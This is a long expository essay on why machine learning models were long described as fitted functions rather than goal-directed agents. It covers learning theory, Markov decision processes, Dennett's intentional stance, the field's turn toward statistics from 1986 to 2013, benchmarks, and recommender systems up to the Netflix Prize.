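# Machine learning models as fitted functions, and why their agency was hard to see

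## Fitted functions, agents and three meanings of "goal"

Machine learning is the part of computer science that uses data, rather than a programmer's explicit rules, to determine how a program behaves. It usually produces a model, which is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic, often with billions of parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs score well on a measure the designers chose.

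People describe a trained model in two different ways. Take a network that picks which article a news site shows to each visitor. An engineer can describe it as a curve fitted to data, which computes a number from the visitor's reading history using parameters chosen because they matched past clicks. Somebody watching the site can describe the same network as trying to keep visitors coming back. The fitted-function picture is the view that the engineer's description is complete, and that a learned model is nothing more than a function from inputs to outputs, chosen because it fits data. The onlooker's description treats the network as an agent, a system that chooses actions according to their effects. Machine learning researchers of the 2000s mostly spoke like the engineer, and it seemed confused to them to say that a model had goals. Whether they were right depends on what happens when a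 function's outputs have consequences, and on which meaning of "goal" is intended.

### Choosing a function from examples

Supervised learning means learning a function from examples that pair an input $x$ with its correct output $y$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts from last year's homework grades and exam results, and looks for a rule that predicts which of this year's students will pass. The rule might be a threshold on the average grade, or a dividing plane through five separate grades. Either way the designers supply a set of candidate functions $f$ and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number for how bad it is to output $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If the output is a number (the task is then regression), the loss is often the squared difference. If the output is a category (classification), it may simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0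 for a right one. The algorithm then searches for the candidate with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The loss function encodes what the designers want. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the call-out. If the same alarm were in a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the best rule might change, even though smoke would behave the same way.

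A low average loss on old examples is of little use by itself, since the function is meant to do well on new ones. The link between the two is the assumption that examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example, old or new, comes independently from one fixed probability distribution $p(x,y)$. Under this assumption, the average loss on the old examples estimates the expected loss on new ones, with an error that can be bounded. Suppose the algorithm picks among $M$ functions using $n$ examples, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The chance that any of the $M$ functions has an expected loss at least $\varepsilon$ above its average on the examples is then at most $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With a thousand functions, ten thousand examples and a margin of 0.03, this bound is about 1 in 65,000.

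A "fixed" distribution must stay the same whichever function the algorithm picks and whatever people then do with the outputs. Seldin's exam rule could break this condition if a school used it to decide who may sit the exam. Barred students would produce no results, so the next year's examples would come from a different population. Seldin's own warning concerns network traffic. Past data may predict congestion on a link quite well, but if operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, they make it false. The guarantees do not cover such feedback loops, in which a model's outputs alter the data that it later receives or is later trained on.

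### When outputs change later inputs

Predictions become useful only when somebody acts on them, as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, point out, and from then on the actions influence the data that people observe. The standard formalism for this situation is the Markov decision process. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it as five items: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$ at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. A policy $\pi$ is a function from states to actions, and the aim is the policy with the highest expected total:

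$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

Reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy when the learner receives only rewards and is not given the correct action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the formula as an instance of maximising expected utility, the classical rule for rational choice.

A policy is a function just as much as a classifier is. What differs is where its inputs come from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set the two cases side by side for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's choices. Write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that come up when $\pi$ is in control, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. Ordinary supervised learning minimises the loss over the states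 that the expert ran into:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

What matters once the learned policy is running is the loss over the states that it brings about itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Here $\pi$ appears twice. A different function gives different answers, and it also meets different questions.

Ignoring this can lead to many more mistakes. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own, because one mistake may lead to situations missing from the expert's record. Ross and colleagues also quote Kääriäinen's exact formula for a sequence-prediction case in which the predictor trains on correct previous outputs but in use receives only its own previous output. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sequence of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would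 be 0.1 if somebody corrected the input each time. The formula gives about 4.7, because an early error carries forward until a second error happens to cancel it.

In sequential decision-making, a function's later inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. This is a narrower condition than the failure of the i.i.d. assumption. The climate, for example, drifts over decades whatever a weather model outputs. Learning from data that follow no fixed distribution is the subject of online learning, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as dropping the i.i.d. assumption and coping with arbitrary sequences. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) locates the key distinction between reinforcement learning and standard deep learning in this dependence on earlier outputs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) remarks that people often start to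 call a program's output "actions" when it changes the program's future percepts.

Dietterich (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning*, described a classifier as a policy for "one-shot" decisions. The classifier receives one patient's symptoms and makes one decision, and the next patient is unrelated to the last. If the next state does not depend on the action, then $d_\pi$ is the same for every $\pi$, the expected total reward splits into a separate term for each step, and a policy that maximises each immediate reward also maximises the total. If the reward is also minus the loss, the problem becomes supervised learning, with the practical difference that a labelled example shows how every possible answer would have scored, while a reward shows only the score of the action taken. Whether the decisions are sequential depends on the surroundings, so nobody could determine it by inspecting the parameters.

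### Two rules for a news site

An invented example shows how much this can matter. On each visit, a news site shows a reader one article, of type A or type B. Readers click on A with probability 0.10 and return for another visit with probability 0.9, whether or not they click. For B, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.8.

A rule that maximises the predicted click picks B. We can instead count every click from one reader until the reader stops coming. If the site always shows A, the first visit yields 0.10 expected clicks, and with probability 0.9 the reader returns and the situation repeats. The expected total $V_A$ therefore satisfies $V_A = 0.10 + 0.9\,V_A$, which gives $V_A = 0.10/(1-0.9) = 1.0$. The same calculation for B gives $0.12/(1-0.8) = 0.6$.

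| Rule | Click on this visit | Return | Expected visits | Expected total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Always B | 0.12 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 |

So a rule that maximises the total picks A. Mixing the two does not help, which the Bellman equation can confirm. An optimal policy must satisfy this equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Showing B today and A from then on is worth $0.12 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 0.92$, which is less than 1.0. Compared with A, B gains 0.02 of a click now but lowers the chance of keeping the reader by 0.1, and a reader who stays is worth one expected click.

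Both rules are functions from reader to article. Both can use the same click model, and that model can be perfectly accurate. The model would get the same score on held-out click records whichever rule the site ran, so the usual measure of quality in supervised learning can't distinguish the rules. The difference between them is also one of degree. If the site discounts clicks on each further visit by a factor $\gamma$, B is better for any $\gamma$ below 5/7 (about 0.71), and A is better above it. The click-maximising rule is the case $\gamma = 0$.

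The choice also changes the site's records. A thousand new readers produce about 10,000 visits under A and 5,000 under B. If some readers are more patient than others, the two rules will also retain different mixes of readers. Engineers who retrain on the records will then fit the next model to a population that the previous model helped shape.

Picking A rather than B does not show that a rule pursues long-run readership. The rule could be a single line of code that always outputs "A", written by an engineer who did the sum on paper. The engineer chose that line because of the two articles' effects, but those effects play no part when the line runs, so the line by itself is not an agent. Later researchers put this condition for agency in causal terms. Whether anything here has a goal depends on what "goal" means.

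### What "goal" can mean

A training objective is the loss or reward that the designers' algorithm optimises by adjusting the model, such as average squared error or total clicks. The objective is part of the training procedure, so after training, engineers can delete the code that computed the loss and the model will run exactly as before.

An internal goal is an objective that the trained system represents inside itself and uses to choose its outputs. Dietterich gives a medical example without using the term. Instead of a classifier, a system can learn $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each diagnosis given the symptoms. The patient or doctor then supplies a table of losses at the time of use, and a short program picks the diagnosis with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the probability of strep throat is 0.2. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1, answering "no strep" has an expected loss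 of 0.2 and answering "strep" 0.8, so the program answers "no strep". If missing the disease has a loss of 10, the expected loss of "no strep" rises to 2.0 and the program answers "strep", without any retraining. Dietterich draws a corresponding distinction for sequential problems. Methods that learn how the world responds to actions can accept a new reward function at the time of use, while methods that learn a policy directly need the reward at the time of learning.

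The news site could use a single line that outputs "A", or a program that stores the click and return rates and calculates which option is worth more. As long as the rates hold, both give the same output for every reader. If readers start returning after B with probability 0.9, always showing B becomes worth $0.12/0.1 = 1.2$. The program that does the calculation switches to B once it has the new figure, while the single line keeps showing A. The diagram of an agent in *Reinforcement Learning* explicitly includes an "internal goal". The agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with this goal, and its policy uses the goal to choose the next action. It is an open question for each trained network whether its parameters implement anything like this. Neither the training objective nor behaviour on familiar inputs settles it.

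An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. The idea comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers a person playing against a chess computer. The player could in principle predict its moves from the physics of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the program (the design stance), but neither is practical with a good machine. Taking the intentional stance works better. The player asks which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the information the machine has. Dennett noted in 1971 that calling something an intentional system does not credit it with real beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably and copiously predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

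That seems to include everything. Dennett's test case is a lectern. One could describe it as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, but this doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do, since everybody already knew. The same is true of the single line that outputs "A". A program that does the sum for ten thousand articles, with rates that change daily, is a better candidate, because an observer who knows the rates can predict its choices by assuming that its goal is long-run clicks, without reading its code.

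*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that a goal must unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. Saying "it wants food" therefore connects facts that physiology would leave separate. A thermostat fails this test because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. The news-site program arguably fails too, because one formula covers all its choices. The test can't quickly settle whether a large network with no such short formula has a goal.

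If Dennett's argument about human beings also holds for networks, a full list of a network's parameters is no evidence against its having a goal. A defender of the fitted-function picture will want to object that anyone who has the parameters can compute every output, so only people who cannot follow the arithmetic need to talk of goals. Dennett answered a version of this objection about people, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians can predict Wall Street from the motions of particles and have no need to think of brokers as wanting anything. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and sounds, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. The Martians would not see what these have in common unless they described them as an order. Anyone is free to adopt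 the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective matter. It seems hard to accept this argument for brokers and reject it for networks.

It is not evidence for an internal goal either. Dennett distinguishes two empirical claims. The first is that behaviour shows the pattern we describe when we talk of beliefs and desires. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. One can doubt the second without doubting the first. An observer may therefore predict a network very well by ascribing a goal to it, yet find nothing inside the network that resembles the goal.

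The fitted-function picture can express a training objective exactly, at least when the objective is a loss averaged over examples, where it is the $\ell$ in the formula that selects $f$. The picture leaves out internal goals, because a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Two programs that produce the same pairing count as the same function, even if only one of them computes with an objective. Where engineers have made the goal a separate input, as with the table of costs in the strep program, the function can include it. But a network's parameters might encode an objective that nobody put there by hand, and then there is no separate input to vary.

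Attributed goals are an intermediate case. They concern behaviour, and therefore the function $f$, but $f$ alone does not determine them. A list that pairs readers with articles is the same whether or not article A brings readers back. To see that showing A serves any end, one also needs the transition probabilities, which are part of the Markov decision process, not of $f$.

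## How machine learning came to see itself as applied statistics, 1986–2013

### Learning as a branch of artificial intelligence

When a group of researchers launched the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, their subject belonged to artificial intelligence and had little to do with statistics. Pat Langley, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, opened the first issue with an editorial, *On Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986). He described the field as the study of how intelligent systems improve their performance over time, and named problem solving, natural language and perception as areas in which to study learning. Researchers in the field tended to work with symbols, such as logical rules, rather than numbers. Langley placed them much closer to artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology than to pattern recognition, the numerical study of how to sort images and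 signals into classes.

The first issue had four papers. One surveyed programs that build decision trees from many examples. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, so building one from examples already meant fitting a function to data. The other three papers had little in common with this one, and presented a model of how early chemists made their discoveries, a method for learning from a single example by explaining it, and a complete cognitive architecture in which every component could learn.

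Problem-solving programs of that period often had literal goals. A delivery planner, for example, would receive a starting situation, a description of the situation wanted, and a list of operators such as loading a parcel or driving a lorry. In means-ends analysis, the program compares the present situation with the wanted one and picks an operator that would remove one of the differences. If the operator's conditions do not yet hold, meeting them becomes a subgoal. The main goal was inside the program, where a person had typed it in and anyone could find it, and engineers discussed it as an ordinary part of their work.

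The statistical alternative was older than the journal. According to Hardt and Recht, researchers on pattern recognition had most of today's core concepts by the late 1960s, including the fixed distribution and the separation of training from testing. The founders of artificial intelligence rejected this numerical work in favour of logic, and pattern recognition continued separately, with its own journals. Researchers who wanted logic-based programs to learn held their first workshop in 1981, and Hardt and Recht find that the early papers read as if they came from a different field. Machine learning began to look like pattern recognition again only in the late 1980s.

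### Langley's complaint of 1997

In the 1986 editorial, Langley dismissed the worry that a specialised journal would fragment artificial intelligence, arguing that learning could not be studied in isolation from the systems that did the learning. Eleven years later, he told a conference that the fragmentation had happened. In *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (Langley, 1997), he recalled the old aim of building a complete agent that perceives, plans, acts and communicates, and complained that machine learning now had little contact with that aim. Researchers were working on making classifiers more accurate and reinforcement learning faster.

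Work on learning for language and vision had grown, but mostly among people who did not call themselves machine learning researchers. They too were recasting their problems as classification. A language researcher would train a program to pick the right sense of a word from the words around it. Vision researchers had traditionally treated understanding an image as a process with many steps, but now typically treated it as a single classification. The work Langley admired was more like that of 1986. PRODIGY, for example, was a planner that used means-ends analysis on large logistics problems and learned by storing parts of earlier plans along with the reasons for choosing them.

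Rodney Brooks, the robot builder who took over MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1997, held a similar view to Langley's. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as speaking of "a retreat into specialized subproblems".

Langley gave three reasons for the change in a footnote. The first was the UCI repository, a collection of data sets at his old university that the graduate student David Aha had put online in the late 1980s. It made experiments with supervised learning very easy. Researchers could download a table and measure a new classifier's accuracy the same day, but they still needed an environment in which to test a new planner. The second reason was corporate interest in data mining, which rewarded work on classification. The third was the mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods, the standard technique in reinforcement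 learning.

Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) surveyed the papers from the field's main conference of 2011. Of the 148 that reported experiments, 55 used data from the UCI archive, and 34 used only UCI or synthetic data. Wagstaff also quotes Jaime Carbonell, who complained in 1992, when he was editor of *Machine Learning*, that researchers used the UCI data to measure classification accuracy "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Wagstaff cites Langley's 2011 editorial in the same journal, *The changing science of machine learning*, for the view that the archive had pushed research towards classification and regression at the expense of other problems. The editorial called the resulting contests "mindless comparisons among the performance of algorithms", a phrase Wagstaff quotes.

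It may seem odd that Langley blamed reinforcement learning as well, since its subject is how to act. Part of his objection was that most experiments used "grid worlds", toy mazes made of squares, with little evidence that the results would carry over to anything realistic. The other part concerned the method itself. A temporal-difference learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward from each state $s$. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it adjusts the estimate:

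$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Suppose a corridor has three rooms, with a reward of 1 for leaving the last, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. All estimates start at 0. After one walk through the corridor, the third room's estimate is 0.5 and the others are still 0. On the second walk the middle room rises to 0.25, because it leads to a room that now has a value, and the third room rises to 0.75. On the third walk the first room rises to 0.125. The effect of the reward spreads back one room per walk, and the learner doesn't need a map, which helps explain why people liked the method.

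When a problem had too many states to list, researchers fitted a function that estimated the long-run reward of each action in each state. Langley objected that this treated every state as an independent classification problem. He preferred SAMUEL, a system that used a genetic algorithm to search through whole strategies made of interacting rules. It scored each strategy by its overall behaviour on tasks such as evading a simulated heat-seeking missile.

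Langley was right about the form of the standard method but seems to have been only half right about its content. Like any regression, the fitted function takes in one state and one action and outputs one number. But that number is a long-run value, like those for the news site's two articles, so the states are not independent. A program that shows the article with the higher value looks just like a classifier with two labels, and only the values account for what happens later. A researcher could therefore spend a career on reinforcement learning and still accurately describe the result as a fitted function.

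Langley's three causes concern convenience, money and mathematical taste, and none is an argument that learning programs cannot have goals. Cristianini, writing for a European conference on artificial intelligence in 2012, analysed the turn to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, in which new assumptions and values replace old ones. This fits Langley's account. Researchers stopped building complete agents because other work was better rewarded, and they did not need to refute the idea first.

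### What statistics supplied

Statistics already had a theory of decisions, with actions in it. Hardt and Recht credit the statistician Abraham Wald with formalising classification, in 1939, as optimal decision making under a known probability model. In the general form of Wald's theory, the world is in some unknown state $\theta$, and the statistician sees data $X$ whose distribution depends on $\theta$. A decision rule $\delta$ turns the data into an action, and a loss $L(\theta,a)$ gives the cost of taking action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. The quality of the rule is its risk, the expected loss:

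$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\theta,\delta(X))\big]$$

A medical classifier fits statistical decision theory: the state is the patient's disease, the data are the symptoms, and the action is the diagnosis. Unlike a Markov decision process, the formula has no next state for the action to influence. Wald did study decisions over time in the 1940s, in tests where an inspector decides after each item whether to accept a batch, reject it or examine another item. The inspector's choices affect how many items are inspected, but they do not change the items. People trained in this tradition could use the word "action" every day without thinking of anything that steers its surroundings.

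Wald's theory assumed that the statistician knew the probabilities. The Soviet-born mathematician Vladimir Vapnik worked on the case where only a sample is available. He summarized the fitted-function view in the abstract of *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, writing that "learning is posed as a problem of function estimation". The theory dates from the late 1960s. According to Vapnik's *An overview of statistical learning theory* (1999), it remained pure analysis until the mid-1990s, when it led to a practical algorithm, the support vector machine.

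Vapnik's theory dealt with a gap in the simpler guarantee for $M$ candidate functions. A dividing plane can sit in infinitely many positions, so $M$ is infinite and that bound is useless. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of capacity, $h$. It is the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a sheet of paper $h$ is 3. A line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen. One standard form of the resulting bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ for every function in the class at once:

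$$R(f)\le R_{\text{emp}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)-\ln\frac{\eta}{4}}{n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the error rate on the $n$ examples and $R$ is the expected error rate on new ones. The class of planes over five exam grades has a capacity of $h=6$. With 10,000 examples and $\eta=0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.08 for this class. For a class with a capacity of 600, it is about 0.52, which makes the guarantee worthless for a yes-or-no question. Vapnik's remedy, structural risk minimisation, is to order classes by capacity and choose the function with the smallest sum of training error and the square-root term.

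The generalization bound was an advance because it let researchers judge when to trust a flexible function without knowing what process had produced the data. It also shaped what they counted as a question about learning. The bound depends on the sample size, the capacity and the training error, but not on what people do with the function's outputs. In the preface to *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), Vapnik wrote that almost any question in statistical science had an analogue in learning theory.

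The statistician Leo Breiman described the same attitude in practice. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$. One culture of statisticians assumes a model of what is inside the box, for example that $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and draws conclusions from the fitted weights. The other culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function $f(x)$ that predicts $y$ well on cases held back from the fitting. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture, and the other 2%, along with many people in other fields, in the second. He argued that the majority was mistaken, because its conclusions were about the mechanism of its own model and could be wrong if that mechanism was a poor copy of nature's.

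Breiman had reached this view during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he needed to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He fitted a decision tree to 25,000 compounds, using a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time on another 5,000. A fitted function was enough for this task because the predictions could not affect whether a compound contained chlorine.

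In another project, in the 1970s, the agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead. Breiman's $x$ held more than 450 weather measurements and $y$ was the next day's ozone, with five years of data for fitting and two for testing. He could leave traffic out of the equation because commuting hardly varied from one weekday to the next. But the forecast was meant for issuing warnings, and at the highest alert level the authorities told government workers not to drive to work. A good enough forecast would have changed the traffic, and with it the ozone. The project failed because the predictor raised too many false alarms, so this feedback never occurred.

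Breiman also found that accuracy does not determine what is inside a model. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman worried that each solution gave a different picture of nature. The result also matters for internal goals, because if test accuracy is the only criterion, two networks that compute in quite different ways count as equally good, and there is little reason to look inside either.

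So when people called machine learning applied statistics, they meant the statistics practiced by Breiman's 2%. That minority's practices have since spread well beyond computer science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, publications using deep learning have grown faster than overall output in all four broad domains of science, while those using linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind.

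### The self-image in textbooks and courses

By 2003, machine learning textbooks introduced the field through fitted functions. Thomas Dietterich, a leading machine learning researcher, wrote that year that the first task a reader would see in such a textbook was supervised classification. He was answering critics who asked where the reasoning had gone, and he admitted that students of psychology and philosophy found the task remote from everyday human learning. His paper begins with the standard model of an agent in artificial intelligence, which receives observations and instructions, including goals, and uses an inference engine to work out what to do. Dietterich observed that most machine learning skipped the inference engine and learned a direct function from inputs to actions.

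He gave several reasons, most of them good. Direct functions run faster and need fewer assumptions about the data, and researchers could score them directly, without an inference engine. He added that virtually every learning system had only a single task. Designers of such a system gain little by storing knowledge in separate pieces to recombine later. By the same reasoning, a program built only to read postcodes did not need a separate, explicit goal.

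Dietterich's two examples of textbooks were Duda, Hart and Stork's *Pattern Classification* and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), by contrast, designs a program that learns to play draughts in its first chapter, and the last of its thirteen chapters is about reinforcement learning. Later books covered the subject less. None of the eighteen chapters in the 2009 edition of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman covers it. Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) and Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012) both describe it briefly in their introductions but treat it as beyond their scope.

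Andrew Ng's free online course of 2011 introduced a very large audience to machine learning. It covered regression, classification, neural networks, clustering and recommender systems, but not reinforcement learning. The omission is better explained by what a beginner can use than by any doubt about the subject's importance, since Ng had used reinforcement learning to control autonomous helicopters, work that Dietterich cites, and included it in his course for Stanford students. Even so, many people who learned the field through the online course had never seen a learning system whose outputs changed its next inputs. A decade later, Hardt and Recht still listed their thorough treatment of sequential models among the ways their book differed from how the subject was usually taught.

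Around 2013 the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Rise of the Machines* that statistics and machine learning are both the science of learning from data and are "identical in intent". He listed topics from the leading machine learning journal and conference, such as sparse regression, density estimation and model selection, and said the papers could just as well have appeared in statistics journals. He told his colleagues to feel blessed that "a second group of Statisticians has appeared".

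Wasserman did see differences. Machine learning researchers expected an algorithm to come with a proof that it would finish in reasonable time, while statisticians accepted methods that might never find the best answer. Statisticians took more care to quantify uncertainty. He also listed topics that machine learning researchers studied and statisticians neglected, including online learning and sequential game theory, which had started in statistics. Reinforcement learning is on neither list. Wasserman was urging statistics departments to modernise, so he naturally picked topics his readers would recognise. The essay is therefore better evidence of how the field looked to a friendly statistician than of all the work being done in it.

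### Agents in the same journals

Anyone who read *Machine Learning*, the field's main journal, in these years would have regularly come across learning agents. Richard Sutton's paper on temporal differences appeared there in 1988, two years after the journal began. The bibliography of Dietterich's paper lists further work on reinforcement learning from the journal in 1992 and 1993, and from the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2000. In 1995, Dietterich and Wei Zhang applied reinforcement learning to a NASA scheduling problem.

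Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998) used the vocabulary that was missing elsewhere. It calls the learner an agent and everything outside the learner its environment, and it gives the agent the goal of collecting as much reward as possible over the long run. Machine learning researchers of the time therefore had a language for goals. A large minority used it in print, and their colleagues did not treat them as cranks.

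In Sutton and Barto, however, "goal" means only the reward signal, which the designers choose. The book places the calculation of reward outside the agent, so that the agent cannot alter it at will. The goal is therefore a training objective. After training, the result may be just a table of values, like the three numbers for the rooms in the corridor, and the theory does not specify whether the reward is represented inside it. A reader could accept the whole book and still believe that training produces only a function.

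The two groups also shared a mathematical language. According to Hardt and Recht, researchers realised only in the 1990s that reinforcement learning methods approximated dynamic programming, a technique for planning over time that Richard Bellman formulated in 1954. People from artificial intelligence and operations research then used neural networks to approximate the functions that dynamic programming requires. This made reinforcement learning more respectable and more powerful, and gave its practitioners another reason to describe their work as function approximation.

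### What the statistical picture did well

Researchers had good reason for this change, because they had seen what happened without agreed measurements. In 1958 the US Navy announced the perceptron, a machine that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by computing a weighted sum. Hardt and Recht quote the *New York Times*, which reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Calling the perceptron a linear function helped protect the public from such nonsense.

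Language research also had this problem, though less visibly. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with senior researchers about the years before benchmarks. The US defence research agency DARPA gave money without requiring specific results, and researchers showed toy demonstrations to a small group of colleagues. One interviewee recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" As the field grew, researchers could no longer rely on personal acquaintance to keep track of who had achieved what.

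Benchmarks let researchers compare methods without taking each other's word for the results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a data set split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to identify the digit in a small image of handwriting. An unknown researcher could enter a new method and beat a famous laboratory.

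Breiman's paper reports that his random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, cut the error rate in recognising printed letters from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4%. On postcode digits, a forest with standard settings had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network that AT&T Bell Laboratories had built by hand for the task and 4.1% for a support vector machine. The three methods come from different schools and work very differently, but a shared test set made it possible to rank them. Breiman reported the result even though his own favourite method came last.

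Some of this success came from breaking a rule of statistics. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". A test set gives a reliable error estimate if researchers choose their function before they see how it scores. If they look at the score, adjust the method and try again, the function starts to depend on the test data, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be reliable. Statisticians therefore recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers published theirs on the internet. The resulting rankings turned out to be informative, even though this practice should have made the scores mean little.

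In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson combined interviews with computational analysis and traced a narrowing of research to this period. They argue that the narrowing brought deep learning its successes but left problems such as explainability and social harm unsolved. Wagstaff found that of the 148 papers with experiments at the 2011 conference, only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises but nowhere near enough for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

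Wagstaff was concerned about usefulness, but testing models on benchmarks also made their agency hard to notice. A benchmark such as MNIST is a fixed file, so the next image is the same whether or not a classifier mistakes a 7 for a 1. Its scores therefore could not show how a model affects its surroundings. Researchers could learn that only from systems whose outputs were put to use, and by 2011 companies had been running such systems for years.

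## Deployed systems that acted but were described as predictors, 2002–2015

By the time Wagstaff counted the field's data sets, learned models were choosing what millions of people saw on shopping, news and search sites. Many of these models were part of recommender systems, which pick items from a catalogue to show each user. These systems had feedback loops, because a recommendation can change what the user does next, and that behaviour becomes training data for the next model. Most engineers still described the systems as predictors of ratings or clicks. A few treated them as making decisions over time, and one group compared the two approaches on paying customers.

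### The Netflix Prize, 2006–2009

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommender, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from 1 to 5, a customer would give to a film, and Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could make the predictions 10% more accurate. *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize*, a blog post from the middle of the contest, describes the data as more than 100 million ratings, which about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Netflix kept back a few million further ratings for the entrants to predict, and scored them by root mean squared error:

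$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)}\left(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui}\right)^2}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is the rating that customer $u$ gave to film $i$, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction, and $n$ is the number of ratings held out. This is the square root of the average squared loss used in ordinary regression, and taking the root does not change the ranking of the entries. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so it was typically wrong by a little under one star. The target was 0.8572.

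The winning improvement in the Netflix Prize took almost three years to reach. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team of former rivals, won with a 10.06% improvement, submitting its entry 20 minutes before another team matched it.

As a benchmark, the contest gave outsiders a large set of real data, and after it began, researchers could no longer impress anyone by beating a mediocre algorithm on a toy problem. But the data was a fixed file that did not record what Netflix had recommended to anyone, so even a model with an RMSE of zero could not show which recommendations would change what customers rented. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a customer would give five stars to the next film in a favourite series and four to an obscure documentary. If the customer is going to rent the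 sequel anyway, recommending it achieves nothing, while recommending the documentary might lead to a rental that would not otherwise happen.

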